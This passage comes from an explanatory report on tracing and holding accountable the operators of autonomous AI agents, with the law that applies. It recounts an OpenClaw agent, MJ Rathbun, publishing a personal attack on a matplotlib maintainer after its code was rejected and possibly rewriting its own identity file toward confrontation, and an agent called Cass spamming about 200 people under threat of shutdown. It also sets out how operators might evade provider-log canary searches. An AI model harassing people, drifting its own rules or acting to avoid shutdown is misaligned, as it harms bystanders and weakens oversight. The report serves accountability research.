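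Most hobby agents fall outside these duties because writing essays, trading memecoins and thanking programmers are not high-risk uses. The Act also excludes purely personal use, which covers many hobbyists. A company's agent could be exempt only because its use is not high-risk. An agent that dismissed staff in the EU, as Luna did in San Francisco, would probably be high-risk, because the Act's list of sensitive uses includes decisions about ending employment.

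Even where Article 12 applies, it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Technical standards may add detail. Zhao reports that in September 2026 an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval.

### Publishing the whole log

Publishing everything let Willison reconstruct the Pike email by the next day without asking Sage for anything. It also exposes people who never agreed to be part of an experiment. The transcripts contained Pike's email address, which Willison removed before he published the messages.

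The Village's emails carry a notice that conversations with the agents are public by default and that people should not share anything private. The notice warns recipients before they reply, if they read it, but it can't protect someone whose details the agent has already found and recorded.

Operators can keep good evidence without publishing the whole log. They could publish the agent's actions and the log's hashes, and keep outsiders' messages in a private copy that a trusted third party also holds. If someone later disputes an email, the third party can check it against the published hash.

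Outsiders' messages don't have to stay in the log forever, either. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log in which the chain covers hashes of the private content, so the operator can erase an old message and the chain still passes its check. However, a hash of something short, such as an email address, is easy to test against a list of guesses. Adding a long random number before computing the hash prevents this, provided the operator erases that number along with the message.

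The logs are also too long for one person to keep up with. At ten seconds for each of the 1.14 million turns in the Village data, one person would need about 3,200 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work, and the agents would have produced far more by then. Binksmith acknowledges that there is a great deal the Village's own team doesn't look into or notice. AI Digest now offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 to people who study the data. risenlab's *AgentLogs*, a collection of agent sessions linked to GitHub, is also large, with 64 million log entries.

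Models can help people read logs, as Claude Code did for Willison, but he already knew he was looking for Rob Pike. The Village data also includes about 800 model-written summaries. AI Digest warns that they contain inaccuracies because the model could not see what happened inside the agents' computer sessions.

A public log is therefore more useful for investigating a complaint than for preventing one. To notice problems sooner, an operator could use ordinary software to flag a few kinds of entry, such as changes to the identity file, messages without an approval, and emails to people the agent has never contacted. A daily list of new recipients would take a minute or two to read. On the morning of 25 December, it would have shown Anders Hejlsberg's name almost half an hour before the agent wrote to Pike.

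## How an unidentified agent is traced to its operator

Attribution means establishing which operator is behind an agent's public actions. Rob Pike could find out who was behind an email he received because it named the AI Village and Sage published the Village's transcripts. Scott Shambaugh had no comparable information in February 2026, when an agent published an article attacking him. He tried to identify the operator from the agent's activity record, and the operator eventually came forward anonymously.

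### The article about Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On 10 February, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun sent the project a small change from the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. The change was meant to speed up matplotlib, and NDTV's *AI bot tries to publicly shame developer after its code gets rejected* puts the suggested gain at about 36%. Shambaugh turned the change down because the project had reserved that task for people.

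In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he found the possible improvement himself. He spent longer describing and testing it than making the change would have taken, because he wanted to give a beginner an easy first contribution. Matplotlib also requires a person to be involved in any new code. The maintainers later decided that the gain varied too much between machines, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone.

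The agent replied on GitHub with a link to an article of about 1,100 words on its blog, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Willison (2026), in a note also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, quotes the comment, in which the agent told Shambaugh to "judge the code, not the coder" and accused him of prejudice. According to Mossdorf, in *WTF*, the agent complained in the article that Shambaugh's 25% improvement had been welcome while its own 36% improvement was not. The agent had also researched Shambaugh, and he says it got obvious facts wrong.

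The agent then published an apology, in which it promised to read projects' guidelines and write about the work instead of the people. It left the first article online and kept submitting code to other projects.

Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly in discussions that linked directly to its article. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then covered the dispute using quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Ars Technica retracted the story after he complained, but the agent's article had no publisher he could complain to.

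### What the operator disclosed

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the article appeared. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints a post by Shambaugh that quotes the operator's statement at length. The operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could find and fix bugs in open-source scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it could not access the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

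The agent managed its own scheduled jobs for checking GitHub mentions, finding projects, submitting code and answering comments. The operator told it to blog often, because reading the blog was easier than getting messages from the agent. The blog was therefore the operator's main way of monitoring the agent, and strangers could read each post as soon as the operator could.

According to the statement, the operator supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the article or reading it before publication. When the agent reported that people were angry, the operator only told it to act more professionally.

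The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology to Shambaugh, which applies only if the experiment "personally harmed" him. The operator never explained why the agent ran for six more days. Shambaugh suspects the operator was too interested in the outcome to stop the agent. He asked the operator to shut it down and GitHub to keep its account as a public record. The account then went quiet.

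The operator also published the agent's identity file. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God", told it not to "stand down" when it was right, and asked it to champion free speech. It kept OpenClaw's standard permission for the agent to edit the file. It forbade being nasty and leaking private information but allowed everything else.

Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains no jailbreak (text designed to get round a model's safety training). An agent with these instructions could plausibly treat a refusal as an injustice and respond with an attack nobody had requested. The rule against nastiness gave little protection, perhaps because it did not define nastiness and the rest of the file encouraged confrontation.

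### What 59 hours of activity can show

Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh could study only the agent's public activity. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, an earlier post in his series on The Shamblog, describes how Robert Lehmann showed him a way to extract that activity from GitHub. Shambaugh then collected a fuller set of data. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the article eight hours into that period.

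Hardly anyone could work at a keyboard for 59 hours, so this was probably not a person posing as an agent and doing it all by hand. But the operator could have produced the same pattern by sending one message during the first eight hours and leaving the agent to do the rest, so the data are poor evidence that the operator gave no order. Shambaugh also looked at the time of day, but he thinks the result mostly reflected when Americans were online, because the agent often reacted to other people's comments.

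After reading the operator's statement, he considered three explanations.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval | 75% | The research and writing happened too fast for a person; the identity file encouraged confrontation; the agent apologised and attacked nobody else |
| The operator ordered or approved the article | 20% | The operator could message the agent throughout, waited six days to come forward, and stayed anonymous |
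| A person posed as an agent | 5% | Nobody had recorded such an attack by an agent before, and people pose as agents elsewhere |

Shambaugh thinks the operator wrote some of the combative lines in the identity file and the agent added or changed others. Some lines contain human-looking mistakes, while others read like AI writing. The operator claims not to know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added. If the agent wrote them, they would be an example of the drift that can happen when an agent edits its own files.

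The odds are Shambaugh's personal judgement, and much of the evidence counts only against the 5% explanation, that the operator wrote the article. For instance, the operator's statement contains spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts use straight ones. That suggests two authors, but it doesn't show whether the operator told the agent to write the article.

To choose between the other two explanations, Shambaugh relies heavily on the operator's word and the lack of an obvious motive. Someone did create a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story taking off, but he thinks unconnected opportunists were responsible. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well act this way on its own, but pointed out that a person could easily prompt one to do so. Someone who trusts the operator less could reasonably put the odds that the operator told the agent to do it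 well above 20%.

### What remains unknown

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* omits the operator's name and the model that wrote the article. The public record also lacks the operator's messages during the 59 hours and any dated versions of the identity file. The agent published its own copy of the file, which matches the operator's copy but lacks the last few lines. But the operator could post to the agent's blog, so the two copies are not independent evidence.

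The agent's statements aren't much help in identifying its operator either. In one comment, it wrote that its operator had told it not to waste time arguing with maintainers, and that this instruction came only after the matplotlib incident. But it also said that it had deployed itself and given itself this instruction. Shambaugh considered the comment too confused to rely on.

He had asked anyone claiming the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of its accounts. This is a good way to prove control of an account without giving a name, but it cannot show whether the person is telling the truth about what happened a week before.

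Shambaugh argues that whether an operator ordered the attack or the agent started it unprompted matters less than people think, because it is alarming either that people can now automate harassment or that agents can start it themselves. That is true for the person attacked, but one reader of Shambaugh's blog objected that blurring the two lets people pass off deliberate behaviour as a software error. The remedies also differ, because an operator who orders attacks has to be stopped personally, while an unprompted attack is a reason to change identity files and supervise agents more closely.

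### Finding an account through the model provider

The model provider could have answered many of these questions, but it needs something to search for. Chocron and colleagues propose planting a distinctive piece of content, which they call a canary, and looking for it in providers' logs:

1. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts the canary where the agent will read it. This could be a reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19 in a reply to one of its messages.
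2. The agent reads the message, and its scaffold sends the text to the model provider as part of a prompt. The authority records the time.
3. The authority sends the canary and a narrow time window to each provider taking part. The providers search the sessions that were active in that window.
4. A provider that finds a match looks up the customer account behind the session. It can warn or suspend the customer, or pass the match to the authority for an investigation or legal proceedings.

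If the agent does not accept messages, the authority has to predict which page or person it will visit next and plant the canary there. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the canary and the search finds nothing.

A code works only if it reaches the model unchanged. Some scaffolds summarise web pages or transcribe phone calls before the model reads them, and an operator who wants to hide can have another program rewrite everything the agent reads. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use features of meaning and style, such as a caller's mood or the purpose and layout of a web page. Rewording a message usually leaves these features intact, and removing them may also remove information the agent needs for its task.

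Many innocent sessions contain an angry caller, so a match on one feature is not enough. The authority secretly chooses k features from a list of n, and the provider reports any session in which it detects at least m of them. To avoid a match, the operator has to remove at least k − m + 1 of the chosen features without knowing which they are.

Suppose the list has 30 features, the authority chooses five, and a match requires three. To avoid a match, the operator has to remove at least three of the five. Removing ten features from the list would be enough about 19% of the time, and removing 15 would be enough half the time. The operator would have to remove 28 to be certain of avoiding a match. This calculation assumes that the provider detects every remaining feature.

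### Detection and error rates

When nobody tried to evade detection, exact searches found every code that Chocron and colleagues had planted in conversations and in the websites used for hacking exercises. Codes in web pages were a little harder to find, because ordinary processing can discard parts of a page before the model reads it. Even when another model extracted the page's content, each kind of visible code they report was preserved more than 60% of the time.

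They tested the features of meaning and style in three settings: conversations written by a small language model, pages from a public archive of the web, and an agent solving 15 hacking exercises. In the results below, the authority always chose five features. "Targeted rewriting" means the operator knew the whole list and rewrote every feature it found.

| Setting | Features needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked items wrongly matched |
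|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting nearly defeated the search in conversations, where each feature appears in only a few places. But when the authority planted nine features, the provider still found 84.7% of the marked conversations, and the rewriting more than doubled the length of the messages and lost over a quarter of their names and numbers.

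An operator can also discard anything that contains m or more features from the list. This prevents every match but also discards ordinary material. In tests with seven or nine planted features, it discarded 84% of unmarked conversations, 46% of web pages and 43% of exercise sessions. A support agent could not work with such losses, although a scammer with thousands of targets might accept them.

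Even low error rates can implicate many people. If 10,000 conversations are active in the time window, an error rate of 1.5% produces 150 false matches, and the 10.6% rate for web pages would produce 1,060. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the result as a ranked list for people to review. The authority could plant a second, different set of features, which would cut the 150 false matches to about two if the errors in the two rounds were unrelated. The errors would probably be related, though, because a customer with an unusual writing style might match both times. A long random code largely avoids this problem.

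Nobody has reported testing the method on a provider's real logs. The marked web pages and exercise sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the features easier to detect. The error rate for the hacking exercises comes from only 150 unmarked sessions.

### What defeats the search

The method cannot identify operators who run the model on private hardware. Shambaugh worries most about this group, since open models already run on many personal computers and will become more capable. An operator who rents an open model from a hosting company can still be traced if that company keeps logs.

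Providers can also undermine the method by deleting their logs quickly or refusing to take part. An agent that posts without reading anything never picks up a canary. Even a correct match identifies only an account, which may be registered under a false name or accessed with a stolen key. And if hidden instructions on a web page have hijacked the agent, the account holder is partly a victim.

### What it could have done about MJ Rathbun

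Chocron and colleagues published their proposal months after the incident, but it would have been fairly easy to use on MJ Rathbun, which checked GitHub for mentions and replied to them. GitHub could have posted a comment containing a random code, and the agent's reply would have shown roughly when it read the comment. Nothing in the operator's statement suggests that a program rewrote comments before they reached the model.

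Because the operator regularly switched providers, the authority would have had to ask several companies, but whichever one handled that comment would have had the code in its logs. If the operator sometimes used a local model, the authority might have needed to try again.

A provider might not have needed a canary. A model wrote the article before it appeared online, so a provider that stored its models' outputs could have searched them for a sentence from the article. Limiting the search to the hours before publication would have excluded everyone who quoted the article later. The prompt in the same session might also have shown whether the operator ordered the article, which the public record cannot show.

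GitHub would have done better to post a public code before the story spread, because other people's agents could read it too. When Shambaugh asked chatbots to research his case, they often broke off. Readers of his blog thought the reason was a string that people had posted all over the agent's GitHub pages, which makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue. If they were right, a code in the same place would have turned up in the chatbot sessions of reporters and onlookers.

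### Identifiers and registers

Tracing begins after something has gone wrong, but an agent identifier would already be in place. The agent would show websites this credential, which links it to its operator. GitHub could have used one to contact MJ Rathbun's operator on the first day. GitHub's terms already require a responsible person for each account, but a person can sign up with a disposable email address.

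Several internet drafts propose such credentials. Morrison (2026), in *Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals*, explains that they mostly use a chain of delegation, in which the agent shows who authorised it, who authorised that party, and so on to the start. A website then trusts the agent about as much as it trusts whoever is at the start of the chain. One draft requires the chain to start with a person or organisation that others can verify. Another provides for requests that nobody in particular has authorised, which should be distinguishable from other requests. A third lets agents act on their own behalf but doesn't explain how they would register.

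Morrison's own draft covers agents with no person or organisation behind them. The agent sends a signed statement to a public register, naming itself as the only party. Once the agent has paid a fee, the register adds the statement to a log whose entries nobody can delete. The agent can then earn money whenever somebody pays to look up its record. To stop agents from paying themselves, Morrison suggests ignoring payments from the same record and capping what an agent can earn.

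Such a register would let people recognise the same agent from one week to the next and could cut off its earnings, but it would not have given Shambaugh anyone to contact. An agent counts as ownerless if one field in its credential is empty, so an operator who wants to hide could leave that field blank. ALMA, Tenner and MJ Rathbun each had someone who started and paid for them, however little that person did afterwards. The draft is one person's proposal and expires on 8 January 2027, and Morrison's software for it is unfinished.

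The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, but NIST is not a regulator and cannot make hobbyists adopt a standard. Identifiers would have more effect if large platforms refused agents without them. Operators could still pass their agents off as people, and an operator who deliberately spread an agent's work over several providers might not register under a real name. Identifiers therefore work best for tracing operators who are willing to be found, while searching providers' logs can also trace some who are not.

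### Privacy and false accusations

Operators can have good reasons to stay anonymous. An angry crowd may go after a hobbyist over a mistake, and MJ Rathbun's operator wrote of a "mob". Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but did not publish them, to avoid starting a witch hunt.

Amateur investigations can also point to the wrong person. One reader of The Shamblog ran a reverse image search on the agent's profile photo and found Mary Jane Rathbun, an American crustacean zoologist who died in 1943. If the operator had used the name and face of a living person, that person might have received the abuse.

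The search that Chocron and colleagues propose exposes fewer people than a public register of operators would. Nobody has to register in advance, and the authority never sees unrelated customers' sessions. Providers would accept requests only from approved authorities, limit the number of requests and log each one for auditors. Somebody would also review each match before acting on it.

The same technique could identify people who have done nothing wrong. For example, a canary in a leaked document could reveal a journalist who asked a chatbot to summarise it. The search can't distinguish a journalist from a harasser, so protecting innocent people depends on who may request a search and for what reasons. Chocron and colleagues would allow requests from platforms and infrastructure companies as well as the police. That is a wide group to trust with unmasking people, so it would be sensible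 to require a court order before any provider reveals a name.

A match also proves only that a model read the marked text through a particular account. The customer may have come across the text by chance, or someone may have forwarded it to the customer's agent to frame the customer. Before suspending anyone, the provider should check that the same session, or another on the account, produced the harmful message. For a weaker match, the provider could ask the customer to check on their agent. Such a request would have been useful to MJ Rathbun's operator.

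A register could also keep operators' names sealed and give the public only a number, much as a licence plate identifies a car without naming its owner. People could then complain about an agent without learning who runs it. Whoever maintains the register would have to protect the names from hackers, and operators who did not sign up would still be missing from it.

### Proving that no person is posting

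Sometimes people want to establish that an account's posts come from an agent and not from a person pretending to be one. This question came up on Moltbook, a social network where agents post and vote and people can watch. Willison explains that Moltbook relies on OpenClaw skills, bundles of instructions and scripts that users can add to their agents.

In the AI Incident Database's reprint, Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study estimating that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. He adds that it is unclear whether these people typed the posts or prompted agents to write them. An operator who suggests a topic to an agent is doing something quite different from a person who writes the post.

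Shambaugh counts this estimate as evidence that a person might have posed as MJ Rathbun, but an estimate for Moltbook doesn't apply well to GitHub. A person on Moltbook gains attention by sounding like a machine, whereas Shambaugh refused the code on GitHub because it came from an agent. The 5% probability he gives to a human impostor is therefore compatible with a much higher share of impostors on Moltbook.

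The wording of a post can't prove much, because people can imitate agents and agents can post text that people have written. Nous Research and its partners instead tried to prove who could use the Twitter account of TEE_HEE, an AI agent, by locking its passwords inside secure hardware. The email account behind the Twitter account had no recovery option, so the makers couldn't use one to reset the password from outside.

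The hardware produced its certificate, which included the name of the Twitter account, immediately after the password change. According to Nous Research, a certificate with that name could therefore exist only once the software had sole control. Securing the wallet was simpler, because the software created its key inside the secure hardware and never sent it out. The certificate is harder to check than necessary because the announcement has "TODO" in place of some of the links to the software images.

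Nous Research goes too far when it argues that an AI without such a certificate is just a "sophisticated puppet", because an operator who could interfere may not have done so. Even an agent with sole control of its account is not independent of its makers. TEE_HEE's makers chose its model and wrote the program that prompts it.

A similar certificate for MJ Rathbun could have shown that the operator did not upload the article by hand. It could not have ruled out that the operator told the agent to write it, unless the certified software also blocked or recorded the operator's messages. The article would also have been harder to remove, since the operator would not have had the password. The certificate would not have revealed the operator's name. TEE_HEE's makers, however, listed their online names and organisations in their announcement, so people knew whom to contact even while the makers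 were locked out of the account.

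## Who is responsible for what an agent publishes

Someone who has identified an agent's operator still has to show that the operator is legally responsible for what the agent wrote. No known court ruling has decided this for an agent that published unsupervised, so lawyers rely on rules made for people, companies and simpler software, and on a few recent judgments about AI products.

### Why nobody can sue the agent

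In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. An AI agent doesn't qualify because it is not a legal person, so it cannot agree to act for anyone, own money to pay damages, or be sued. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US law that judges often consult, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Reingold, Danaher and Burns (2026) discuss the MJ Rathbun incident in *When AI Speaks for Itself*, written for the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones. They think that agents should not be liable for what they publish, and that the legal risk falls on the people responsible for them.

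An employer usually has to pay when an employee wrongs somebody in the course of work, even if the employer was not at fault. But this applies only if the employee committed a legal wrong, which a program cannot do. Khaleej Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) quotes law professor Gabriel Weil, who says that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent "very differently, at least for now". A claimant therefore usually has to show what the operator personally did wrong.

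HIIG, a German research institute, sees a responsibility gap in the MJ Rathbun case. Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue that an agent's autonomy need not create one. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises their white paper, which points out that companies have no minds either, yet courts attribute their employees' knowledge and intentions to them. Courts could likewise attribute an agent's conduct to the people behind it. Gervais and Nay suggest five factors for deciding when to treat that conduct as intentional:

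- how far the agent went beyond what a person had directed
- whether it kept pursuing a goal in spite of obstacles
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust
- whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour
- how risky the setting was

No court has adopted these factors as a test. They also mostly describe the agent, so a court would still have to choose between the operator, the scaffold's developers and the model provider.

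In August 2026, a US appeals court ruled in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon. The browser runs on the user's computer, and the agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with directions. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the court concluded from the evidence so far that the user was accessing Amazon's computers and Perplexity was not, because only the user's browser communicated with Amazon.

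An OpenClaw agent works similarly. The operator's machine contacts the website, while the model provider only receives and returns text. The court's reasoning would therefore suggest that the operator is responsible, but the case concerned a law on computer access and a user who had asked the agent to shop. The reasoning might not apply to an agent that a provider hosts on its own machines.

### A false statement about a person

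Under US defamation law, a claimant must generally prove that the defendant published a false and damaging statement of fact about them and was at fault. Publishing means communicating the statement to at least one person other than the claimant. Many claimants must also prove the harm it caused.

According to HIIG, MJ Rathbun's article portrayed Scott Shambaugh as an insecure person acting out of ego and fear of competition. A court would probably treat most of that as opinion, which is not defamation even if it is hurtful. To win a defamation claim, Shambaugh would have to show that the article's factual errors damaged his reputation.

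He would have less trouble proving publication. The operator told the agent to create a blog and post often, and US law does not require a publisher to have read the text. Negligently communicating a statement can be enough. A person can also be liable for unreasonably failing to remove a defamatory statement that they know is displayed on property they control. Courts don't always extend this rule to websites, but it gives an operator a reason to act once somebody complains.

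Fault is harder to prove because defamation law assumes a human speaker, as Law, disrupted's *Defamation and AI* notes. The Daily Record (2025) reports one suggestion for cases with little human involvement: ask what the developers knew, or should have known, when they designed the AI. For an agent with its own identity file, asking the same about the operator would make at least as much sense.

A private person usually has to prove that the defendant was negligent, while a public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. An operator who never read an article cannot have doubted it, so they can have a stronger defence against a public figure than an operator who did read it. However, the US Supreme Court held in 1989 that deliberately avoiding the truth can also meet the standard for public figures. Shambaugh is probably a private person,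 although the operator could argue that he had joined a public controversy.

To show negligence, he could point to the operator's casual replies, such as "respond how you want". The operator denies ordering the attack, but the AI Incident Database's reprint of the operator's statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The word "not" seems to be missing, judging by the surrounding lines, but a claimant's lawyer would still ask to see the original messages.

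English defamation law does not require the claimant to prove fault. The claimant must show serious harm to their reputation, and the publisher must then establish a defence, such as truth or honest opinion. A publisher who did not read the article could be at a disadvantage, because the defence of honest opinion can fail if the defendant did not hold the opinion. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) notes that claimants have only one year to sue. As of November 2025, no UK court had given judgment on a libel claim about AI-generated content.

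### Suing the model provider over a false statement

The best-developed US decision on this favoured the provider. A journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and received the false answer that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025. According to Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*, the court held that OpenAI's warnings would have kept a reasonable reader from taking the output as fact. It also found no negligence, after an expert for OpenAI testified that the company led the industry in trying to reduce such mistakes.

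The facts were unusually favorable to OpenAI. The law firm Quinn Emanuel adds that ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could not open the document he had linked to. He had his own copy and worked out within about 90 minutes that the claim was false. Tedone (2026) doubts that courts can keep assuming users don't take such output as fact, because people increasingly rely on AI at work and in daily life. The assumption is even weaker for an agent's blog, because its readers never see the provider's warnings.

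Two rulings in 2026 were less favourable to a provider. In one, in July, a Delaware judge let the commentator Robby Starbuck proceed with a claim against Google, which alleges that its AI products invented criminal accusations against him. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) explains that at this stage a Delaware court asks only whether the alleged facts are conceivable. Some of the evidence is very weak, such as a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was trusting a program he describes as unreliable, but the judge left that question, and the effect of Google's warnings, for later.

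A court in Munich went further and temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI-generated search summaries. The AI had confused the publishers with other companies. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) quotes a report that the court considered the summaries Google's own statements because they made claims that appeared in none of the linked sources. Users' ability to check the links was not a defence.

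All these cases concern what a company's product told the company's own users. With an OpenClaw agent, the provider sends the text to its customer, whose software then publishes it, so the provider can argue that the customer is the publisher. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who wrote the post about Munich, thinks a provider could be liable if it learns that its software regularly makes a particular false claim and does not act promptly. This reasoning fits a chatbot that gives thousands of people the same answer better than it fits an agent that writes one article.

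### Platform immunity in the United States

In the US, Section 230 protects online services and their users, in most cases, from liability for information provided by others. It would probably protect GitHub from a defamation claim over an agent's blog that it hosts, because GitHub did not write the posts. In the EU, a hosting service loses its protection if it learns of illegal content and doesn't remove it promptly, so a claimant there should report the post to the platform and keep proof of the report.

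It is less clear whether Section 230 protects model providers. Volokh argues that it does not, because the law lets claimants sue anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. A provider whose model turns harmless text into a false accusation seems to fit that description. The Daily Record still listed this question as unresolved in November 2025.

An operator might also claim protection as a user under Section 230. US courts have protected people who passed on other people's messages, so the operator could argue that the provider's model wrote the article and the agent only forwarded it. The argument is weak if the operator wrote the identity file, chose the subject or told the agent to blog, since each of these helps to create the content. If courts accepted the argument and also protected providers, the person defamed would have nobody to sue. Volokh raises this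 problem in arguing against immunity for AI companies, since ordinary Section 230 cases at least leave a human author to sue.

Claimants may try to avoid the problem by suing over a product's design. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube because there was evidence that design features had harmed a child regardless of the content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* expects similar claims against AI companies. A claimant could argue that a scaffold is badly designed if it lets an agent rewrite its own rules and publish without review. But defamatory text harms people through its content, so the design is hard to separate from the content.

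### An unsolicited email

The law on unwanted email depends largely on whether the sender is selling something. In the US, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 covers emails whose main purpose is to promote a product or service. The sender doesn't need the recipient's consent, but must identify the email as an advertisement and include a postal address and a way to opt out. Regulators, state attorneys general and internet access providers can sue under the Act, but recipients cannot. Federal regulators can obtain an order to stop without proving what the sender knew, so an operator's ignorance of what the agent was sending is a poor defence to such an order.

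A reader of Schneier's blog describes an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry in which an agent named Cass ran a business selling novelty mugs. When threatened with shutdown if it made no sale, Cass reportedly emailed about 200 recipients, including a journalist. If a US operator's agent did this without giving a postal address or a way to opt out, the maximum penalty would be over $50,000 per email, or more than $10 million in total, although regulators would be unlikely to seek anything close to that from a hobbyist.

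EU countries generally require consent before anyone sends marketing emails to private individuals, except to existing customers about similar products. Neither these rules nor CAN-SPAM would cover the AI Village's thank-you email to Rob Pike, because it was not marketing.

Data protection law can cover both kinds of email, because an address that identifies someone is personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whoever decides why and how to use the data needs a legal basis. The operator will normally be the one who needs it, even if the agent chose the recipient. The most likely basis is "legitimate interests", which requires the operator to weigh their purpose against the recipient's interests. An operator has a better case if the recipient published the address for enquiries than if the agent extracted it from a code record, as it did with Pike's.

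Unlike the bot disclosure laws, the GDPR also requires an operator who got an address from somewhere other than its owner to say who they are and where they got it, at the latest in their first message. If the GDPR applied, Tenner's email to Schneier would break this rule, because it didn't name the operator.

The GDPR exempts personal activities, but the EU's top court ruled in 2003 that this exemption does not cover putting other people's data on the open internet. A hobbyist exempt from the AI Act's duties could therefore still have duties under the GDPR if their agent blogs about real people. The GDPR mostly applies to operators based in the EU, and to others who offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. It probably does not apply to an American whose agent sends one thank-you note to Berlin.

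To win compensation, the recipient has to prove actual damage as well as a breach of the rules, which would be difficult after a single polite email. A complaint to a data protection authority is free and more realistic. Claims against the model provider or the email service are harder still, since the provider usually processes the data on the operator's behalf and the email service only carries the message. The recipient would have to show that one of them broke its own duties, for instance by using the address for its own purposes.

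### A bad bargain

A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided the best-known case about false information from a company's chatbot, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel.

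Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him false or misleading information, and that he suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 plus interest and fees.

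The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only answered questions. But its reasoning would apply easily to a shopkeeping agent such as Claudius, whose customers couldn't know which of its statements it had checked. It applies less well when a stranger acts on an unexpected email from an agent, because the operator may owe the stranger no duty of care and relying on the email may not be reasonable.

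Some customers want to enforce a bargain rather than claim a loss. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a program can form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions. An operator therefore can't refuse to honor a low price just because nobody approved it. But a buyer who knows, or obviously should know, that a price is a mistake usually cannot enforce it. A customer who paid Andon Labs' agent $1 for a Tesla Cybertruck would almost certainly lose, while one who bought a metal cube slightly below cost could probably keep it.

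When software makes a deal, it is harder to say what the buyer or seller knew. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), in which trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. Because the programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, the court looked at what the programmer on the winning side had known and intended. It refused to treat the contracts as void for mistake. A language-model agent is much less predictable, so what its operator knew and intended on the first day may have little to do with a deal it makes a month later.

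The customer will rarely have a good claim against the model provider. They have no contract with it, and courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between strangers. The provider's terms with the operator usually make the operator responsible for how it uses the output. A payment platform may still reverse a card payment, which can be faster than a lawsuit.

### California's AB 316

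Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue in their defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. This covers operators as well as model providers. The section comes from *Assembly Bill No. 316*, which the governor approved on 13 October 2025. It has been in force since 1 January 2026.

The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". The prohibition removes an excuse but does not make anyone automatically liable. An analysis for the California Legislature discusses it alongside the state's existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The claimant still has to prove a case under that rule or another, and defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and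 how far others were at fault.

In a Californian court, the operator of an agent like MJ Rathbun could not use the defence that the agent acted by itself. The operator could still argue that nobody would expect an agent set up to fix scientific software to attack a volunteer. The two defences rest on much the same facts, so judges will have to decide how far the ban on the first extends. The argument that the attack was unforeseeable will also get weaker over time. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Khaleej Times, says that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

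### The EU's product liability rules

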